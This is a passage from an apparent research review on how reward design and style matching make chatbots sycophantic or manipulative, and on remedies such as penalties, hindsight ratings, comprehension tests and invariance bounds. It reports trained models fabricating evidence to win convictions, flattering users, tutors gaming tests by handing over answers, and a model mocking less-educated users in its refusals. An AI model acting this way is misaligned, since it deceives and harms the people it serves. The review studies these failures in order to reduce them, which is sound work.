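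Their experiment with scoring guidelines, which used no human reactions, points to another source of agreement. Guidelines that stressed one of 20 chosen values led to inappropriate agreement with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 37.9% for neutral guidelines. The largest gap between a value and its opposite was 6.0 points, for supportiveness. Under the supportiveness guidelines, the judge was supposed to favour replies that validated the user's views and mark down those that challenged them.

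Conversation can have a similar effect without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a long personal conversation before a test message, models agreed inappropriately about 2 percentage points more often. This happened even when the conversation had been with somebody else, so a personal conversation with anyone may be enough to make a model more agreeable. A long series of questions about mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement.

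The clearest evidence that style can affect substance is a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Warmth differs from style matching, which could make a model colder toward a brusque user. But a developer who trains a model to sound friendlier can't assume that its facts and advice will stay the same.

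## Could a different reward keep the help and drop the exploitation?

Filters and safety examples did little to improve the therapy chatbot, whose reward stayed the same. Researchers have also tried changing the reward. Some subtract points for dishonest methods. Others replace the listener's immediate reaction with a measure that is harder to influence with charm, such as satisfaction once the outcome is known, or the result of a test.

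### Rewarding a prosecutor for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to win convictions. They used 1,221 cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence for each case. Another played a juror and, after each of three speeches, reported the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It did not depend on whether the defendant was really guilty.

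Neutral jurors started with a belief in guilt of 0.5, and stubborn ones with 0.1. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, shifted a stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average, and the larger Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both averaged 0.86. The largest possible shift from 0.1 is 0.9, so the trained prosecutors left stubborn jurors almost certain of guilt.

They did this partly by inventing evidence. Against stubborn jurors, the models made about one fabricated claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. In one theft case, a trained model cited "a public-house surveillance video". Another language model checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers classed 11 of these as misaligned, such as misrepresenting evidence, making threats or telling the juror what to believe. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more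 than 25% after training. Misaligned strategies also became more common in two tasks the models weren't trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

Lying was unusually easy in the courtroom because the juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed would be true, so invented evidence could be as persuasive as real evidence. Real jurors are more suspicious, but someone who asks a shop's chatbot what a warranty covers will tend to assume the answer is true.

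Some of the fabrication was unintentional. Wei and colleagues gave the models made-up claims and asked whether they were true facts about the case. The models accepted more of these claims the longer they had trained, and more when asked in the middle of the trial than outside it. Training on persuasion had apparently made them worse at telling evidence from made-up claims.

### What the remedies cost

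One remedy was to tell the prosecutor which 31 strategies it could use and which 11 it could not. Before any training, this reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Fine-tuning the models on clean speeches, written either by themselves or by GPT-5.4-mini, reduced misaligned strategies by 16.4% to 45.1%. But training on the juror's beliefs quickly brought the misaligned strategies back. The models used these strategies even though their written reasoning identified them as forbidden.

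The researchers got better results with a penalty, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a game and training for 200 steps. In each table cell, the first figure is for the smaller model and the second is for the larger one.

| Training | Change in belief shift | Change in misaligned strategies per game |
|---|---|---|
| Juror's belief only | +76%, +132% | More than +25% for both |
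| With the penalty | +27.3%, +26.0% | −56.7%, −55.3% |
| With the penalty, after clean speeches by GPT-5.4-mini | +31.0%, +48.5% | −72.1%, −60.5% |

The comparison is rough because the penalized models also had the list of strategies in their instructions and trained for longer. Still, the penalty seems to have removed well over half of the persuasiveness that training would otherwise have added. Some of that persuasiveness came from invented evidence and was not worth keeping.

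The researchers also trained the models to recognize fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

The penalty depends on whether a strategy appears in a game, not on how often, so a prosecutor who has invented one witness can invent five more without increasing the penalty. This may be one reason the penalty reduced distortion less than coercion. The penalty also relies on the model that checks for these strategies. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 95% of the time in a sample of 30 games, which leaves some mistakes to exploit.

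For style, the more serious gap is in the list of 31 permitted strategies, which includes paying compliments to increase liking, building rapport and adapting to the listener's "linguistic styles". Even a perfect checker would therefore let a model persuade listeners by getting them to like it. Training might even strengthen this tendency, because it penalizes invented evidence and leaves rapport as one of the remaining ways to persuade.

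### Ratings after the consequences

A customer who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is partly guessing how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. Another model then simulates the outcome, for example that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the customer needed. The customer rates the chatbot only after learning the outcome.

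The researchers call this hindsight simulation. It works because the model that simulates the outcome can do so without reading the conversation. The chatbot can influence what the customer buys, but not the simulated outcome of that purchase. Raising false hopes therefore doesn't increase the chatbot's reward, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

Liang and colleagues also scored customers' decisions. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. For everyone else, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so a customer who paid £500 when a £400 television would have done scored 0.8. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the decision score fell below zero. Both rose when they trained on hindsight ratings instead.

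They then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good at the end of the conversation, so a shop relying on exit surveys would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The differences afterwards were large, but the task was simple, since participants shopped for a feature the researchers had assigned them and read prewritten answers.

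Hindsight ratings could still go wrong. In the study with people, buyers learned whether the product met their needs, but people who bought nothing learned nothing more. If training worked like this, a chatbot could avoid bad ratings by discouraging people from buying products that would have suited them, much as the booking chatbot talked customers out of their trips. Simulating what would have happened if these people had bought the product would help.

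The rater also remembers the conversation. A customer may forgive a bad purchase if she liked the chatbot that recommended it, so its charm could raise her rating even after she knows how the purchase turned out. Long delays are another problem. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages, and a customer might not learn for years that a warranty is inadequate.

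### Accurate beliefs

Another approach is to test whether the reader ends up believing the truth. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had a model write a paragraph about a topic. A reader then used the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

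This kind of reward, called a proper scoring rule, is highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the real ones. Suppose a warranty would pay out on 60% of the accidents a customer is worried about, and she has come to believe the chance is q. The average reward is:

0.6 × log(q) + 0.4 × log(1 − q)

This comes to −0.67 if she believes 60%, −0.69 if she believes 50% and −0.98 if she believes 90%. A chatbot that oversold the warranty would score worse than one that left her with no idea either way.

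Band and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B. They first taught it to express degrees of confidence, with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", and then trained it on the reward. Its readers made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from models trained only to be factually correct, and their answers were about as accurate or more so. With simulated readers, the benefit extended from trivia to science questions.

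During training, the reader was a program that picked out the possible answers and estimated their probabilities. The program had no feelings that a friendly tone could affect, so the model had little opportunity to learn that charm makes people more likely to believe what it says. For the same reason, the model could not learn which tone helps a nervous customer take in bad news.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much further a buyer's beliefs were from the truth after a sales conversation than before it. A model playing the seller tried to persuade the buyer to view a house that might or might not have each of five features, such as a garage or a basement. If the house has no garage and the buyer's probability that it has one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that feature adds 0.4 to the distance.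 The researchers divided the total change by the number of turns the seller took. Across four kinds of conversation, this measure agreed with people's ratings of deception better than four alternatives did, with a correlation of 0.79.

When Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to minimize this measure of deception, it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its score on the sales task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. They say this was not a significant sacrifice, but a drop of about a quarter might matter to a shop. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations lowered the deception score only to 0.25 but kept the sales score at 0.52. Scores varied a great deal between conversations, and the buyers were language models.

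Both methods cover only the facts someone chose to ask about. If nobody puts water damage on the list, a chatbot can leave it out without penalty. A customer can also have all the facts right and still buy for a bad reason. She may know that the warranty excludes water damage and that she always drops her phone in the sink, but buy the warranty anyway because the chatbot was so nice.

### Good decisions

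Rewarding the quality of the decision would address that customer's case. In the 100-customer example, fitted vocabulary was the best policy when the reward was the number of suited acceptances minus the number of unsuited ones. The decision score in *RLHS* could also serve as a reward, because it depends on the customer's needs and the price she paid.

The difficulty is finding out what each customer needs. If the chatbot helps determine this during the conversation, it can convince a customer that she needs 8K resolution and then sell her a television that has it. Recording her needs beforehand prevents this, but leaves out anything useful she learns from the conversation, such as that she would never notice the difference between 4K and 8K.

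*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a subtler problem, in which good advice leads people to stop looking for better information. Suppose a customer has no idea whether a warranty suits her. Reading the small print would tell her, but the effort would cancel out a fifth of the value of a correct decision. Without advice, she would be right only half the time, so reading is worthwhile and she always decides correctly. With advice from a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, reading would remove only a 15% chance of error, which is not worth the effort. She therefore follows the advice and decides correctly 85% of the time instead of always.

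The customer in this example is acting reasonably, because she is slightly better off once the effort she saved is counted (0.85 compared with 0.80). But a developer who looked only at how informative the advice was would miss that her decisions got worse. According to *Does AI Help or Harm?*, making advice easier to interpret can add to the problem, because it makes the advice more convincing before it is good enough to replace people's own research. Clear language could therefore do harm even when it works only by helping people understand. The paper recommends measuring how much people go on to find out for themselves, as well as what they choose.

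### Cutting the link through liking

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead leave the goal in place but remove the reward for reaching it by a particular route. They apply this method to what they call delicate state, which is anything hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs.

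A customer's liking for a chatbot could be treated as delicate. The style of a reply then affects sales by two routes, and the objective cuts one link, marked here with a cross:

style → understanding → acceptance → reward

style ✕ liking → acceptance → reward

The path-specific reward is calculated with customers' liking held at the level a default reply would have produced, whatever they actually feel. Suppose 50 customers in 100 accept after a plain reply, 58 after a clearer one, 60 after a warmer one, and 68 after one that is both clearer and warmer. An ordinary sales reward favours the last reply. With the plain reply as the default, the path-specific reward is 58 for both of the clearer replies and 50 for the other two, so clarity raises the reward and warmth has no effect on it.

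The developer has to estimate what the default would have produced. Ideally, they would simulate how liking would develop if a trusted policy were talking to the customer. If they can't, they can use a general rule for how liking tends to change, or assume it stays at its starting level.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into a river. The path-specific agent takes the long way round, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A sales chatbot trained this way would have no incentive to make a lonely customer fond of it, but it could still take advantage of a customer who was already fond of it.

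The method was also tested on a simulated article recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Removing the incentive to change users' interests slowed the change with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. A chatbot that habitually echoes people could also influence them without having an incentive to do so.

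Cutting the link between reward and liking also doesn't prevent deception. A chatbot that leaves out a warranty's exclusions can still earn reward through what customers believe about the warranty. A developer could also cut the link between reward and customers' understanding, but then the chatbot would have no incentive to explain anything.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, demonstrated this in a toy game. One player knew a number and sent a signal to another, who had to bet on the number. The sender usually gained when the bet was right, but one time in ten it gained more from a particular wrong bet. When the researchers removed the sender's incentive to influence the bet, the sender learned nothing. Shielding, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects those that fail, produced the best honest policy. But the check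 went through every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with six situations but not in conversation.

The calculation is also hard to do with real people, because nobody can read a warm reply while feeling about the speaker exactly as they would have after a plain one. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't identify these effects without further assumptions, although a simulation can. They add that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe.

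### Comprehension tests

A developer could reward a style only when it helps people understand. Tutor training has come closest to this. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a simulated student retried the same problem with the tutor's words still in view. The tutor could therefore raise the score by giving away the answer, and the researchers needed a judge to penalize this.

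Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, made the test harder to cheat. After the lesson, the student had to solve a new problem of the same type. It could see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. The tutor's reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, so the tutor received 0.5 if the student went from solving the problem 40% of the time to 70%.

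The tutor still gave away solutions in 61% of lessons when its reward depended on the test alone. When the researchers also required it to say nothing false and not to hand over the solution, the figure fell to 31%. The student's measured improvement was almost the same in both cases (0.23 and 0.25), so the test could not distinguish teaching the student from giving away the solution. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it did not lower it either, so the tutor had no incentive to stop.

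Something similar could happen with flattery. Praise and encouragement made up 1.7% of the tutor's teaching moves before training and 2.0% afterwards. Macina and colleagues attribute this small change to a reward that neither favored nor penalized praise and encouragement. If the reward were a comprehension test, training should therefore stop strengthening flattery, but a model that already flattered people might continue to do so.

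For the warranty, the test might ask customers whether the policy would pay out if they dropped their phone in the bath, and have them answer without seeing the conversation. The chatbot would get the same reward for a correct answer whether or not the customer bought the warranty. It could still game the test by drilling customers on likely questions and neglecting everything else. The tutor did something similar when it stopped setting independent work, because each lesson covered a single problem and such work helps only later. Customers in a shop could also decline the test, so a chatbot might raise its average score by trying the patience of anyone who seemed confused until they no longer wanted to take it.

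### Leaving the listener out

The most cautious option is to ignore listeners' reactions altogether. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor on scores from a judge model, which rates the whole lesson on accuracy, guidance, emotional support and several other qualities. The judge takes account of what the student seems to understand, but the tutor can score well even if the student dislikes the lesson.

This removes the direct incentive to manipulate the listener, but the judge can also be biased. Scoring emotional support could encourage agreement with users who are wrong, as the scoring guidelines that stressed supportiveness did. The developer also loses the most direct evidence of what helps a particular person, because a judge has to guess whether a customer would understand a simpler sentence instead of learning it from her answers.

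### Do people listen better to someone they like?

One objection is that liking and comprehension can't be separated cleanly, because people pay more attention to speakers they like. An anxious patient may take in more from a doctor who puts him at ease. The friendly chatbot that helped more people find their embassy may be another example, although it also explained the route better.

This is a serious problem for path-specific objectives, because if liking improves attention and attention improves understanding, holding liking at its default level also removes that gain in understanding. The developer could count the effect of liking that comes through attention, but would then have to measure it separately from the effect that comes through goodwill, and no method above can do that reliably.

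Rewarding comprehension or good decisions doesn't require separating the help from the exploitation. Suppose a friendly opening gets ten more customers to listen to the exclusions, and six of them rightly decide against the warranty. A reward for good decisions encourages the friendliness because those six decisions count as gains, rather than as losses as they would under a reward for sales. Warmth is then rewarded only when it leads to a better result for the customer.

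Warmth that helps someone understand a warranty still makes her fonder of the chatbot, and she may then trust it in a later conversation about something no test covers. These experiments can't show how often this happens because they use simulated students and buyers, and nobody knows whether those grow attached as humans do.

### Who decides what is good for the listener?

Any reward that favours good decisions needs someone to say which decisions are good. A company that does this for its customers could be paternalistic, or could define a good decision as buying its products. Farquhar and colleagues developed their method partly to avoid specifying which preferences people ought to have. It instead removes the incentive to change people's preferences. But they concede that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision. Wei and colleagues made a similar choice when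 they listed time pressure as permitted.

Rewarding sales also requires a judgment about which purchases are good, because it treats all of them as good, including those that customers regret. A debatable standard is therefore usually better than the realistic alternative.

The objectives also differ in how much judgment they require. Testing whether beliefs are accurate requires choosing which facts matter and how to check them, but no view about how people should live. Hindsight ratings let the customer judge the outcome, although the chatbot may have influenced her later opinion. A decision score like the one in *RLHS* uses the customer's own requirements, which works well for choosing a television but much less well for someone who asks whether to leave her husband and doesn't yet know what she wants. For questions like that, it seems safer to reward a chatbot for helping her understand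 her situation than for steering her towards a decision that somebody else has marked as correct.

### What each objective needs

| Objective | What the developer must measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion with a penalty for forbidden methods | Whether a conversation uses any method on the list | Rapport, and any other method that isn't forbidden |
| Ratings after the outcome | What happened after the decision | Missed opportunities, slow harms, and forgiveness for a likeable chatbot |
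| Accurate beliefs | What the listener believes about chosen facts, and whether it is true | Omitted facts that nobody asks about, and informed customers who buy out of fondness |
| Good decisions | What suits each person | A mistaken or manipulated idea of what suits them |
| Path-specific objective | How much the listener would have liked a default reply | Misleading content, and use of liking that already exists |
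| Comprehension test | Answers to new questions without the conversation in view | Untested material, and people who skip the test |
| No listener reactions | A judge's marks for each conversation | The judge's biases, old habits, and ignorance of what helps this person |

For a product like the warranty, the most practical reward probably combines a comprehension test on the exclusions with a score for whether the purchase met needs the customer stated beforehand. The test lowers the reward for hiding the water damage exclusion, and the score lowers it for selling to someone who understands the exclusion but buys anyway because she likes the chatbot. A shop could collect both from a sample of customers. It would also have to leave sales out of the reward and accept that some of its best-informed customers will buy nothing.

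## Can style vary with the listener while the substance stays fixed?

A shop that rewards its chatbot when customers make good decisions has to test those customers or record what they need. Checking what the chatbot tells them is easier, because the developer needs only the replies and doesn't have to measure how customers react. The developer can require that two people who ask the same question in different styles get the same claims, risks and recommendation, stated with the same confidence, however much the wording differs.

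### The same loan question in slang and in formal prose

Suppose two people each need a car for work, and a lender offers them the same loan: £5,000 over three years at 30% a year. The lender can take the car if the borrower misses payments. One person describes the offer and ends with "worth it or nah?" The other asks whether it would be advisable to accept.

A chatbot might tell the first person, "Pricey, mate. You'd pay back about £7,300, and if you miss payments they can take the car. Try a credit union first, cos at 12% it'd be more like £5,900. Pretty sure that's the better shout, if they'll lend to you." It might tell the second that the loan would cost about £7,300 in total and put the car at risk, and that a credit union loan at 12%, costing about £5,900, would very probably be preferable if available. The replies differ in style but have the same substance, as long as "pretty sure"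 and "very probably" express about the same confidence.

Models give different replies each time, so a single pair shows little. The developer could put each version of the question to the model 200 times and count how often the replies include each item of substance. For every item k, the bound is:

|P(reply includes k | slang) − P(reply includes k | formal)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. Confidence is already a number, so the developer can compare its averages directly. With ε set at 10 percentage points, some invented results might look like this:

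| | Slang question | Formal question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the total cost | 95% | 97% | 2 |
| Warns that the lender can take the car | 62% | 92% | 30 |
| Recommends trying a credit union first | 88% | 90% | 2 |
| Average confidence in that recommendation | 85% | 80% | 5 |

This model fails because people who write in slang are much less likely to learn that they could lose the car. The limit has to apply to each item separately, because the four differences average 9.75 points and a limit of 10 on the average would have let the model pass. With 200 replies to each version, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points, so a much stricter limit would need more replies.

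Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give a similar definition for prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They require the model's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone to follow about the same distribution for both prompts. Tone belongs on that list when the prompts differ in race, but including it here would forbid the adaptation the rule is meant to allow. A grading rubric in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is better suited to style, because the grader must ignore wording, tone, warmth, length and level of detail, and look for a meaningful difference in substance.

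That rubric also doesn't cover slight changes of emphasis, which seems risky when the reply is about a loan. A reply that opens with the danger of losing the car may affect a borrower quite differently from one that mentions it in the last line.

The bound limits only the difference between replies, so a chatbot that told everyone to consult a financial adviser would satisfy it. Demir and colleagues started from a model much like this, which treated groups alike but was unhelpful. A developer therefore also needs a minimum, which Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) call a factual floor in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Every user should get the same core facts when relevant, in whatever tone suits them.

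### Warmth can cost accuracy

The rule assumes that a model can change its style without changing the facts it gives. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to preserve each reply's exact meaning and accuracy. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies and asked them questions with known answers.

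The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. This is smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, but still large for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

The size of the gap also depended on the user's message. When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. A chatbot that adapted its style by becoming warm only with unhappy users might give those users the worst information.

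Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were shorter, but accounting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

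These results don't show that every friendly style makes a chatbot less accurate. The rewriting added validating language as well as informal wording and expressions of empathy, and validating someone is close to agreeing with them. A chatbot that used slang and contractions without telling people that their feelings made sense might lose less accuracy, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test these features separately. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

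Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be, but one model's performance still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

### Knowing more about the user

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested how a short description of the user affects nine models' replies. The descriptions gave randomly chosen details such as age, education and personality. Another model compared the replies with and without the description, so a figure of 50% in the table below means the description made no difference.

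| Share of pairs in which the personalized reply did this more | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's emotions | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedged or deferred | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

A model can become gentler without becoming more agreeable. In the moral judgements, which concerned disputes where other people had already decided that the user was at fault, personalized replies were more soothing than generic ones but blamed the user about as often. In personal advice, personalized replies questioned the user's framing more often than generic ones did.

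However, Kelley and Riedl treat hedging as part of a reply's emotional manner, while under the fixed-substance rule, confidence is part of the substance. If the chatbot tells one borrower that the lender can take the car and tells another that this might possibly be an issue, the second borrower gets a weaker warning. Under that rule, personalization often did change the substance. The comparisons show how often this happened, but not how large the changes were.

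The results were worse in debates. Users agreed or disagreed with the model's position, and in 70.4% of pairs the model was more open to their view when it had a description of them. A neutral text of similar length had no such effect. Over ten rounds of argument, a description alone did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often, but rebuttals that drew on the user's supposed personal experience did. Those rebuttals may have contained new reasons as well as personal details. Kelley and Riedl also ran the longer debates with only one model.

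Memory of earlier conversations seems to cause more trouble. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 tests of whether chatbots misuse what they remember about people. Adding a memory system lowered a model's overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. Much of that fall came from needless personal references and repetitive answers, which may annoy people without misleading them. But resistance to users' factual errors also fell. GPT-4o-mini's score for this dropped from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

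The memory systems retrieved notes about the user even when the notes had nothing to do with the question, and the models gave each word of the notes more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Filtering or compressing the notes helped only partly and often made the chatbot worse at using memory when it should.

### Users who seem less educated or less fluent

People whose writing least resembles a model's training text may have the most to gain from adaptation, but they often get worse answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for users with less education or with English as a second language. Accuracy dropped most for users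 with both.

Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography of the user. The researchers found patronizing or mocking language in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users. One reply began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" This is a bad case of style matching because the model imitated how it supposed the person talked and withheld an answer it gave to other people.

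The models date from 2024, and the invented biographies were close to caricature. The biographies also described the user explicitly, so the experiment does not show how a model would respond to someone whose background showed only in their writing. *Lost in Translation* (2026) comes closer to testing writing style. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at different levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models.

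The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they mirrored a prompt's vocabulary and organization. If someone asks for help with a job application because their English is limited, a reply that matches their English doesn't give them the help they need. In such tasks, style is part of what the user asked for, so it can't vary as freely as in a conversation about a loan.

Less fluent requests also got worse responses. Each one-point drop in an aspect of fluency, rated on a four-point scale, went with a drop of 0.04 to 0.14 points in quality, rated on a five-point scale. Making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. But some of the loss had little to do with style, because one aspect of fluency was how fully the writer developed their ideas, and a vague request gives any helper less to work with. Human reviewers also gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original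 meaning, so some of the less fluent versions may have asked for something slightly different.

### How far instructions and training can close the gap

Yousefi and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling the model what it must not leave out. They gave six models questions about quitting smoking from 12 invented people of different ages and levels of expertise, and collected 2,880 replies. Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of replies to teenagers and 88% of replies to middle-aged and retired people. The gap between age groups ranged from 32 to 67 percentage points across the six models.

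The researchers then added an instruction to give everyone the same core facts while adapting vocabulary, tone and examples. The gaps shrank to between 2 and 10 points. This is encouraging because it suggests that models can avoid much of the difference when instructed to.

The same instruction affected overall quality differently from model to model. It raised the number of core facts in Claude Sonnet's replies from 3.7 to 5.1 out of 7 but lowered the number in Grok 4.3's from 6.1 to 5.5. Grok's replies also became about half as long, and the share that mentioned health risks fell from 83% to 63%. Because Grok's users got less information even as their treatment became more equal, a limit on differences between users needs to be paired with a minimum standard for the information they all receive.

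Counting facts can also mislead. When the questions came from pregnant women, the models were instructed not to recommend prescription medicines. Most models kept naming the medicines but warned against them, and the researchers' automatic count could not distinguish warnings from recommendations. A check on the loan replies would similarly have to record whether the chatbot advised for or against the loan, not just whether it mentioned the loan.

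Training seems harder to get right than instructions. Demir and colleagues started with a small model that treated people almost the same regardless of race or gender, and trained it with an ordinary reward for helpful replies. It became more helpful, but its advice, the ability its replies assumed people had, and its tone came to differ more between groups. The reward model contributed because it could score the same reply differently when only the race or gender in the prompt changed.

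They tried four ways of training the model to treat paired prompts alike. Training it to predict similar next words for both prompts in a pair worked well on multiple-choice tests, but its longer replies began alike and then diverged. The most successful method rewrote each reply for the other person, for example by changing "she" to "he", and scored it alongside the replies that person would have received. Every method slowed the growth of the differences, but none prevented it.

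The best method would be difficult to apply to style, because a program can swap pronouns by fixed rules, but turning a slang reply into a formal one takes another language model. That model might soften a warning or add a missing one, and the developer would be comparing the second model's mistakes instead of the chatbot's.

### Which differences are justified?

Even a perfect version of the rule would be too strict if it ignored what people need. A pharmacist asking about a medicine may want exact doses, while a new patient needs to know what the medicine is for. Yousefi and colleagues point out that prescription medicines for quitting smoking are not recommended for minors, so a teenager and an adult should get different advice. They would still let a chatbot name the medicines to the teenager and explain why those drugs are not the first choice at that age.

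The repair is to compare only people with the same needs. If n stands for a person's relevant needs, and s and s′ for two styles, the bound becomes:

|P(reply includes k | s, n) − P(reply includes k | s′, n)| ≤ ε

This leaves a developer to decide what counts as a need. I would allow the following differences.

| What differs between two users | What may change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
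| Circumstances, such as age, income or pregnancy | The facts and the recommendation | Accuracy, and honesty about uncertainty |
| What they already know | How much the reply explains | Any fact that could change the decision, even if only in a phrase |
| What they ask for, such as a short answer | Length, order and detail | The recommendation and the main risks |
| Mood | Tone, pace and offers of support | Claims, risks and confidence |
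| Slang, dialect or spelling | Wording | All of the substance |

Prior knowledge is the easiest of these to misjudge. Five of the six models that Yousefi and colleagues tested gave self-described experts fewer core facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices 4.2 facts out of 7 and experts 2.7. One of the experts was a lung specialist who secretly smoked. Such a doctor may know that a medicine exists but never have considered taking it, so mentioning it briefly could still help. The experts also differed from the novices in their jobs and smoking histories, so their expertise may not explain the whole gap.

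A chatbot that infers users' needs from their style will often be wrong, even if people who write in slang are on average younger or know less about loans. The users it misjudges won't know what it left out. Allowing such inferences also makes it easier to justify different treatment of users by a system trained on sales. It seems safer for the chatbot to act on a need only when the user has stated or confirmed it, even though this means asking more questions. When it can't ask, it can include the fact it would otherwise have left out.

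Demir and colleagues used a method that is useful for the harder cases. Working with experts in each subject, they labelled pairs of prompts by whether the replies should match, should differ or could do either. Anyone who decided that the replies should differ had to name the specific content that would change. The researchers acknowledge that people can dispute these decisions, but critics can at least assess the written reasons.

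The checklist should also cover practical steps, because a reply can contain every fact and still be less useful. According to *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), giving a model a persona often made its relationship advice sound warmer but omit practical help, such as what to say and in what order. For the loan, the checklist should include how to apply to a credit union as well as the advice to do so.

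### When the same words win more belief

Suppose the chatbot passes the test and gives both borrowers the same information. Of 100 people who write in slang, 70 would try the credit union after a formal reply and 80 after a slangy one. The difference in substance is zero, so the chatbot stays within the bound whether the ten extra people understood the advice better or just liked the chatbot more.

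In some of these cases, the style affects what people think the reply says. Kelley and Riedl note that users may take a very empathetic reply as agreement, even when a careful reading shows that it disagrees with them. A borrower who reads "totally get why you want this" may not register the warning that follows. A developer can catch this by checking what readers understood as well as what the reply says, though that requires trials with people.

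Some people understand a reply but trust it more because of how it sounds. Forbidding chatbots to adapt their style would not solve this problem, because any fixed style will resemble the way some users write. A chatbot that always writes in polished standard English already matches the style of its more educated users, and they may trust it more for that reason. A developer can still limit how much the chatbot adds to this effect.

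### Limiting how far style can shift

A developer could cap how far a chatbot shifts from its usual style towards the user's. Suppose the developer measures the distance between styles from 0 to 100 and allows a shift of 20. The chatbot can then fully match someone whose style is 15 points from its own, but can go only a quarter of the way towards someone 80 points away. The cap therefore restricts adaptation most for the users whose style differs most from the chatbot's, and doesn't affect those who already write like it.

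A single cap also treats helpful and ingratiating changes alike. Short sentences and pet names both count as shifts in style, though research on elderspeak suggests that short sentences often help while pet names offend. A better version would set separate limits. The chatbot could freely change its sentence length, jargon, layout and language, which can all make a message easier to follow, but it would have much less freedom to adopt a user's slang, repeat their favorite phrases or declare affection for them.

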